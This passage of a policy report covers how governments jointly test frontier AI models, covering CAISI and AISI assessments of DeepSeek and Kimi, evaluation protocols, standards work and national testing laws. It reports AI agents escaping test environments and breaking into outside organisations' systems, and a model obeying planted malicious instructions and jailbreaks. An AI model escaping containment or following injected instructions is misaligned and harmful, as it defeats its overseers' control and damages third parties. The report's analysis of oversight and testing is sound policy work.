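In a statistical analysis of both test sets together, neither the prompts nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. When a tool was removed, the agents usually found another way to run Python, though they used far more tokens. Temperature had a clear effect only on Model E, so two governments could agree on a temperature and still treat the two models unequally. Seah and colleagues think the effect didn't appear in Model F because other settings limited how random its answers could be.

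The full report is the better source for this finding, because the summary on UK AISI's website, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

Chance also affected the results. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode challenges in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly any steadier between five and ten. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But AISI later found that stronger models could make good use of 50 million tokens on hacking tasks, so countries that write a fixed budget into a shared method would have to keep revising it.

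The faults in the test setup are more worrying because they could lead countries to agree on an inaccurate result. If three governments copy the same faulty test, they may get the same score and all underestimate the model. One challenge required a file from the internet that people could download through an ordinary browser but the agents' test computer couldn't reach. Both models failed all ten attempts. The instructions for another challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

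### A joint test closer to an extreme risk

None of the network's exercises tested whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, or whether it could escape human control. The hacking challenges came closest to testing an extreme risk, but they are puzzles, and the models succeeded in only about one in ten attempts at the harder set, Cybench. Members may be more willing to share tests about plagiarism than tests about pathogens, so the exercises show little about how members would cooperate on the tests that most need to be kept secret.

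The network's members have since concentrated on written guidance, which they completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI says their next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. That July, two members, UK AISI and CAISI, also jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for a more serious danger, its cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its planned deadline for publishing the weights.

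The two institutes tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code it wanted, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

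Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes had disabled the American models' outer safeguards for the comparison. They could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser flaws alone. They also published a single set of figures, so the assessment doesn't show whether the British and American institutes would have reached the same result separately.

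### Two accounts of DeepSeek V4

CAISI has also tested several Chinese open-weight models without a partner, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the model is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performs like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Both can be right about the tests they chose. These are some of CAISI's own scores:

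| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Harder science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

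CAISI agrees that the two models are about level on mathematics and science, but DeepSeek V4 falls behind on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI mainly criticizes DeepSeek for selecting which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results. Private tests also protect against contamination. The gap between the models is 5 points on the public software test and 16 on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek V4 had seen some of the public answers in training. But the private test also involves a different kind of work, so the model may just be worse at it.

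DeepSeek could also object to CAISI's methods. CAISI ran the longer tasks on a limited token budget, using a ready-made agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. It acknowledges that its scores on the public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it had set up the model correctly. That is a good check, but it doesn't cover tool use, where most of the disagreement lies. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the challenges.

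The eight-month figure depends on another choice. CAISI combined the tests with a method that examiners use to compare students:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

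The formula gives each model a single ability score, even though DeepSeek V4 matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics and trails it in hacking. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. More weight on mathematics would shorten the lag, and more weight on hacking would probably lengthen it. The hacking score is more useful than the lag in months to a government worried about cyberattacks.

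#### When the two countries want different answers

CAISI also measures how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and has found higher rates in Chinese than in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 7 percent of the party's talking points in English and 26 percent in Chinese. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi, so these figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

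China's standard for generative AI requires developers to guard against violations of "core socialist values", so a Chinese assessor may require an answer that CAISI counts as censorship. The US and Chinese governments could therefore agree on exactly what a model said and still give it opposite grades, and better measurement wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

The US government has also given China reasons to doubt that the testing is neutral. In a statement quoted by NIST, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared American and "adversary AI" and showed that American AI "dominates". The evaluation did find serious weaknesses. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it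 was given. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of malicious requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI's later work is some evidence that it doesn't just report what its minister would like. In 2025 it found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but it later found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on American models, but that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

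### Why there is no simple conversion

The hacking exercise suggests that if two offices use different methods, they often can't reliably convert one office's scores into the other's. For example, if both tested an older model and London's score was five points lower than Washington's, adding five points to London's score for the next model could give the wrong result. In the exercise, the same change in temperature greatly reduced one model's score and barely affected the other's. Similarly, a correction for lenient AI judges would fail in Mandarin, where the judges were too strict.

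The pilot's approach worked better. Singapore and the United States resolved a 6.5-point difference because each could read the other's code and transcripts. Their experts still met every week, although the governments were friendly, the model was open-weight, and the arithmetic test was public. American and Chinese testers could also run the same weights, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish them. But to resolve their differences over PortBench, CAISI would have to show Chinese testers the private questions that make the test worth running.

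## Common protocols and technical standards

Testers can avoid much of this work by agreeing beforehand on an evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures for choosing test items, prompting the model and scoring its answers. Without a shared protocol, even careful institutes can publish very different figures for the same behaviour.

Suppose London and Washington both test a model that solves a certain hacking task on 20 percent of single attempts, and both apply a risk threshold of 50 percent. London reports the average over single attempts, which is 20 percent. Washington gives the model runs of five independent attempts and counts a run as solved if any attempt succeeds. All five attempts fail with a probability of 0.8⁵, about 33 percent, so Washington reports 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The model is below the threshold in London and above it in Washington, and neither institute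 has made a mistake. Other scoring rules would produce other figures:

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 20% |
| At least one success in five | 67% |
| At least three successes in five | 6% |
| Five successes in five | 0.03% |

It makes sense to count any success if an attacker can keep trying, and to require five successes out of five for a job in which every failure is costly.

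Brussels could convert London's single-attempt score into Washington's five-attempt score for one task, but not for a set of tasks, because an average doesn't show how the successes are spread. Consider three models that each average 20 percent on single attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance on every task will solve about 67 percent of them within five attempts. One that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others will solve only 20 percent. One with a 40 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest will solve about 46 percent, just under the threshold. With the result of every attempt, Brussels could tell these models apart. It could also work out a single-attempt score from Washington's data, but if London tried each task only once, Brussels would have to run the test again to get a five-attempt score.

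The number of attempts is one of many choices that have to match. Most of the others appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed in July 2026.

| What testers must fix | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Items | A corrected or enlarged version of a question set may be easier or harder |
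| Prompts | The same wording may suit one model and confuse another |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and reasoning effort change the answers, which can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the host groups requests |
| Attempts | More attempts give more chances of success, and the scoring rule decides how much that matters |
| Tools and budget | An agent with internet access may look up the answer, and one that runs out of tokens fails |
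| Safeguards | Refusals lower a capability score, and a jailbreak may raise it again |
| Scoring | Two graders, or two programs that extract the final answer, may mark the same text differently |
| Model version and host | Two hosts may run materially different copies under the same name |
| Logs | Without them, nobody can find out which of the other differences mattered |

Two estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind other models show why it is hard to compare institutes' results. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models, based on five subjects. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on hacking alone. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI's estimate is shorter even though hacking was one of DeepSeek's weaker subjects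 in CAISI's tests. The two figures don't show whether the institutes disagree about the model, because each chose its own tasks and its own way of calculating a lag.

### What the NAAIMES guidance covers

NAAIMES separates how testers score answers from how they get the model to produce them. Scoring should always be comparable, but testers may adapt the prompts and settings when they want to know the most each model can do.

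This advice is mainly about comparing models with one another. If two governments test the same model and each adapts the prompts and settings to get the model's best performance, the gap between their scores will partly reflect differences in their skill at elicitation. They could get round this by testing twice. They would first use an identical set-up, to check that their software, hosts and graders give matching results. Each would then try to get the highest score it could, and both would treat the higher of the two as the better guide to what the model can do.

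Identical scoring is also hard to achieve when another AI model does the marking, as the network's joint exercises showed. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check AI judges against human marks on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or marking schemes. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can mark easily instead of the ability they care about.

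Under the record-keeping rules, evaluators should keep complete logs and label each one as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody later mistakes a trial for a result. They should also number each version of the test. In NAAIMES's example scheme, going from version 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 means a significant redesign, 1.1.0 means an addition or adjustment, and 1.0.1 means a bug fix. But even a bug fix can change a score substantially, as one did with Singapore's arithmetic score in the network's pilot exercise. Governments should therefore compare scores only if the whole version number matches.

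NAAIMES also considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before the testers start work on the model. In the hacking example, an office that had committed to averaging single attempts could not switch to counting any success in five attempts after seeing that the choice determined whether the model crossed the threshold.

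The guidance covers only a small part of an extreme-risk assessment. It deals with existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions that a program or an AI judge can mark. It excludes safeguard tests, agent tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It also excludes the design of new tests and any assessment that requires an expert to judge professional-level work.

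It would therefore help two governments compare scores on DualChem, the chemistry question set, but not results from attacks on a simulated network such as Zero Energy, laboratory trials with novices, or attempts to get past a biology filter. They would also have to decide for themselves what DualChem score should worry them. NAAIMES chose this starting point because new private evaluators will probably run automated tests first. It says many of the practices also apply to agents, and it may cover the excluded subjects later.

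### The February consensus and the American draft

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which the network's members agreed. The guidance grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. They should also state how uncertain the results are, check their quality even when resources are short, and consider different languages and cultures. These are modest demands, but a foreign authority could cite them when it asks a developer or another institute for missing information.

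The members left five questions open. They hadn't settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm), what evaluators should do first when resources are limited, or how much they should disclose. They agreed that report templates help, but not on how flexible the templates should be. The fifth question was how to test a whole AI system, including the filters, tools and instructions around the model.

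A test of the model alone is easier to repeat, particularly if its weights are open, but a test of the whole system, including its filters, is a better guide to what customers can do with it. However, the developer may change a filter without changing the model's name, and a bank that builds its own product on the model has a different system from the developer's chatbot. A government could therefore accept a foreign test of the model and still need to test the products that people in its own country use.

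The members agree that evaluators should test systems, but there is not yet a scientific consensus on how best to do so. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since written a paper on this. According to UK AISI, the paper covers how to identify the relevant risks and build realistic test environments, and recommends measuring how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

Much of the network's guidance draws on an American document. On 30 January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft for technical staff who test language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft has a wider scope than the NAAIMES guidance, which refers readers to it for advice on agents. NIST took comments until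 31 March. In July, NAAIMES was still citing the January draft, which NIST may yet revise.

AI 800-2 is voluntary, but people may use its methods for decisions with legal or financial consequences. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (The Box Commons, 2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance, insurance and the credentials of outside parties. It asks NIST to address testing for certification and to treat a model's behavioural safety as a separate subject. A question set that helps a company choose between two models may be far too weak to certify that either is safe.

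The United States has been open about its aims for the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI takes part in the network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese official could quote that statement as a reason not to adopt the protocol, even though keeping complete logs is good practice in any country.

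Statistical methods may be easier to agree on. In AI 800-3, NIST analyzed the results of 22 frontier models on three public tests, using statistical models that allow for some questions being harder than others. In many cases, these measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Two institutes with the same scores but different formulas for uncertainty could disagree about whether a difference in scores was due to chance, and they could settle this without revealing any test questions.

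### Shared software

AISI made its testing software, Inspect, freely available in May 2024. Testers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different companies' models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, other government institutions use Inspect for their own evaluations. Apollo Research switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

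The Playbook, which AISI released in June 2026, describes the equipment that testers need around Inspect, such as isolated computers for running untrusted code and systems for hosting the largest open-weight models. AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build much of this from scratch. A government setting up a new testing body could save a good deal of time by copying the setup the Playbook describes.

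Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers another testing tool, Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. NAAIMES names both Inspect and Moonshot as frameworks that reduce programming errors and make results easier to repeat. There is much stronger evidence that frontier evaluators use Inspect than that they use Moonshot.

Shared software would probably have prevented part of the gap between the Singaporean and American arithmetic scores in the network's pilot. But two offices can run the same Inspect test with different prompts, tools and token budgets. A bug in shared software would also affect every office's results.

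Some newer tools make it harder to standardize how many attempts a model gets at each question. AISI's optstop continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but two offices that use it may give a model different numbers of attempts at the same question, so they would have to agree on a rule for stopping instead of a number of attempts.

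Tests of agents need common rules as well as common software. If one laboratory allows an agent to search the internet and another treats searching as cheating, their scores measure different things. NIST therefore suggests that the field standardise what agents may use and do in each test, which would also make cheating easier to recognise.

### Formal standards and the stage they have reached

A formal standard is a text that a recognised body adopts after consultation and a vote. Legislators, auditors and buyers can then refer to it. The NAAIMES guidance and AI 800-2 are not formal standards. Most international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of ISO and IEC. The two organisations published general guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020, and in 2025 they were preparing a newer series on AI testing, numbered 42119.

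NIST has tried to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments for standards bodies to build on. One covers the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. NIST intends it as a general framework that will fit with ISO/IEC testing standards and help people apply them. In a detailed outline, NIST asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization". It took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, with a first public draft to follow.

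The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for the EU's AI Act since 2023, at the European Commission's request. They missed their original deadline of April 2025 and released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. These standards are for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on its Code of Practice. According to NAAIMES, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't produced by a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The NAAIMES guidance could help developers with reproducibility, though only for automated tests.

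AISI's plan is at an earlier stage. In a speech on 22 September 2026, the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI intends to work out best practice with developers and others, and this "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it doesn't want to mandate requirements. The plan covers more than testing because AISI thinks risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model.

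*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes like AISI bring to standards work technical expertise, foreign contacts, the ability to bring people together and the standing of a government body. They also know which tests have failed in practice. But AISI depends on developers for access to models, so it may find it harder to insist on practices they dislike.

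### Whether it is too early

Developers are among those who want common methods. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected repeatedly to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The companies would benefit from facing one test instead of several, but their complaint is reasonable, because a company can't currently assume that evidence it prepares for one institute will satisfy another. Standards would also help governments and buyers who can't judge a test for themselves, and would give developers less room to choose test settings that make their models look good.

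The main objection is that a standard could keep weak methods in use. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, called the measurement science of AI safety relatively immature in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Its later report on testing for dangerous capabilities, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes itself as a snapshot of current practice because the science is advancing so quickly.

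Judging by AISI's hacking tests, a standard that had fixed the token budget at 2.5 million would now lead testers to greatly underestimate the length of tasks the best models can complete. ISO standards usually take around three years to write. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A developer that passed an obsolete test could still say truthfully that it had met the standard.

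*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that existing standards for managing AI risk often remain abstract, weren't designed for frontier AI and aren't updated quickly enough. It still recommends combining the systematic approach of international standards with the more specific contents of companies' safety frameworks.

The objection applies much more strongly to standardising particular tests than to standardising records. Version numbers, complete logs, disclosure of settings and statements of uncertainty should be as useful for the models of 2029 as for today's. Question sets, token budgets and lists of known attacks will go out of date, so a standard could instead specify a procedure for choosing them. For example, it could require testers to raise the token budget until the score stops rising, or to report that it was still rising when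 they stopped. This would cost more than testing at a fixed budget, and two offices might stop at different points, but both would have to disclose where.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal plan in which a regulator would set safety standards that could be raised but never lowered. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The rule against lowering standards would protect them from lobbying, but it could make a useless test harder to drop, because dropping the test might look like lowering the standard.

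NIST's draft AI 200-2 carries almost no risk of freezing methods, because it sets out four stages by which an organisation can design its own assessment, as an alternative to what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. This approach suits organisations that use AI for different purposes, such as a hospital and a bank, but two governments could both follow the draft faithfully and produce results that could not be compared.

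NIST's new testing programme uses a common set of hidden data to prevent contamination. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* dates the programme to July 2026. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it isn't yet a test of extreme risks. If NIST extended it to hacking or biology, NIST could replace questions that are no longer useful without waiting for a standards committee. Other countries would then have to take NIST's scores on trust or persuade it to share the questions.

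## What the EU, the United States, China and others require to be tested

A developer that follows every shared protocol still has to check which models each government wants tested, and for which dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, most of them American. All nine call on developers to write down how they manage severe risks, publish at least a shortened version, assess their models and reduce the risks they find. They differ on which models and harms these duties cover. China also requires an assessment before a model is released to the public, but the compulsory part mostly concerns the content of the model's output.

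| | EU | US federal government | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | California and New York: over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion, whatever their size |
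| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights | Hacking; the White House Accord adds biological and chemical threats | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | 31 content risks, including political speech, discrimination and privacy |
| Who tests | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Government testers, if the developer agrees; the Accord adds an outside auditor | The developer; Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The provider or a firm it hires; officials review the result |
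| Reports | Safety framework, model report and serious incidents to the AI Office | Voluntary incident reports to federal agencies | Published framework; incidents to the state within 15 days (California, Illinois) or 72 hours (New York) | Assessment report and filing to the authorities |
| After a bad result | The Commission can order changes, restrict the model or fine the provider | No legal penalty | The developer must follow its own framework; fines for violations | The provider must fix the service before opening it to the public |

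### The EU's duties and the Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act sorts models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Its basic duties start at about 10²³ operations and consist mainly of technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate smaller models too. Providers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

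The Act states these four duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

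A signatory writes a safety framework, evaluates its models before release and sends the AI Office a model report on the tests and the remaining risk. The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because qualified evaluators are scarce, according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026).

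The Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a company network. The test has internal validity if the score reflects the model's hacking ability rather than a password the testers left on the network by mistake. It has external validity if a model that succeeds there would also succeed against real companies. It is reproducible if a second team with the same model and materials would get about the same score.

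These aims can conflict. Open internet access makes the test more like a real attack, but the internet changes daily, so a second team can't recreate the conditions. A closed network is easier to recreate but less realistic.

Christoph describes a proposal by RAND researchers for a European task force that would pursue the same three qualities and a fourth, portability, so that authorities elsewhere can use the results. Without portability, a provider could meet the Code's three requirements with a report that only officials in Brussels can interpret.

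The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report. It can also make a provider withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office has 38 more staff for this work, as Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

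The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then test the model itself.

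#### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Commission's first large case will probably concern the escapes of July 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Senior Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not share the companies' warnings.

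In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for details, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing them on 6 December.

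The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents at all. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters probably had in mind planned trials rather than escapes.

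Much therefore depends on whether the models involved, or earlier versions, were already on the market. If the exemption covers every test of an unreleased model, the EU could punish a developer for failing to assess a risk to customers but not for an attack that happened during the assessment. If it doesn't, a developer could be fined because of tests the Act requires. The prospect of a fine might make developers more careful about containment, or more reluctant to run realistic tests.

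### Voluntary federal testing and binding state laws in America

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance.

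Only hacking ability counts towards the designation. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't published it. The threshold is based on a secret test, so a foreign government that heard a model was not "covered" would have little idea how capable the model was.

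The centre now called CAISSI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. These cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But no law establishes the centre permanently. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent director and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence.

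#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
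2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord's third layer goes further than the laws of California and New York, which don't require an outside check. But the signatories haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes. One company could ask its auditor to attack its monitoring system for a month, another could ask only for a review of its written procedures, and both would have kept their promise. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says legislators may eventually turn the measures into law. For now the Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called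 it morally binding.

The federal government has also published guidance on escapes like those of July. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, including strictly limiting network access, attacking their own monitors, and getting approval from senior leaders before a test starts or resumes. The agencies ask organisations to report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to other testing bodies, but companies can decline to make them.

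#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover models that help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human involvement, or evade their developer's control. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

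SB 53 doesn't set a score at which a developer must hold a model back. If a test goes badly, the developer has to do what it promised in its own framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike California's law, does not protect whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Both states let developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator and ask them only to disclose whether they did. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both bills required developers to hire one, but legislators removed the requirement.

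Illinois kept the requirement for independent audits. Its SB 315 also starts in 2027, and large frontier developers will need an audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company followed its framework, but the framework itself may be weak.

These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a lighter national law that would override them.

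### China's compulsory assessment and its voluntary risk framework

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research that a company doesn't offer to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Rules for internet services from 2018 let the provider do the assessment itself or hire a specialist, and require it to submit the report before the service opens.

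China's national standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks to assess, in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in services with special safety needs. The technical document that preceded the standard also required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Neither the EU nor the American states set a comparable limit on unnecessary refusals.

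The duties continue after launch. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for example by further training) and inform the authorities. Article 19 lets inspectors ask about the training data and how the algorithm works. Chinese regulators can therefore demand information that foreign testers rarely get, but they mostly use it to control content.

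China addresses extreme risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. These risks overlap closely with the concerns of the EU and California. But the framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to test for either risk before release. A Chinese company could comply with the binding rules without measuring whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen.

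### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

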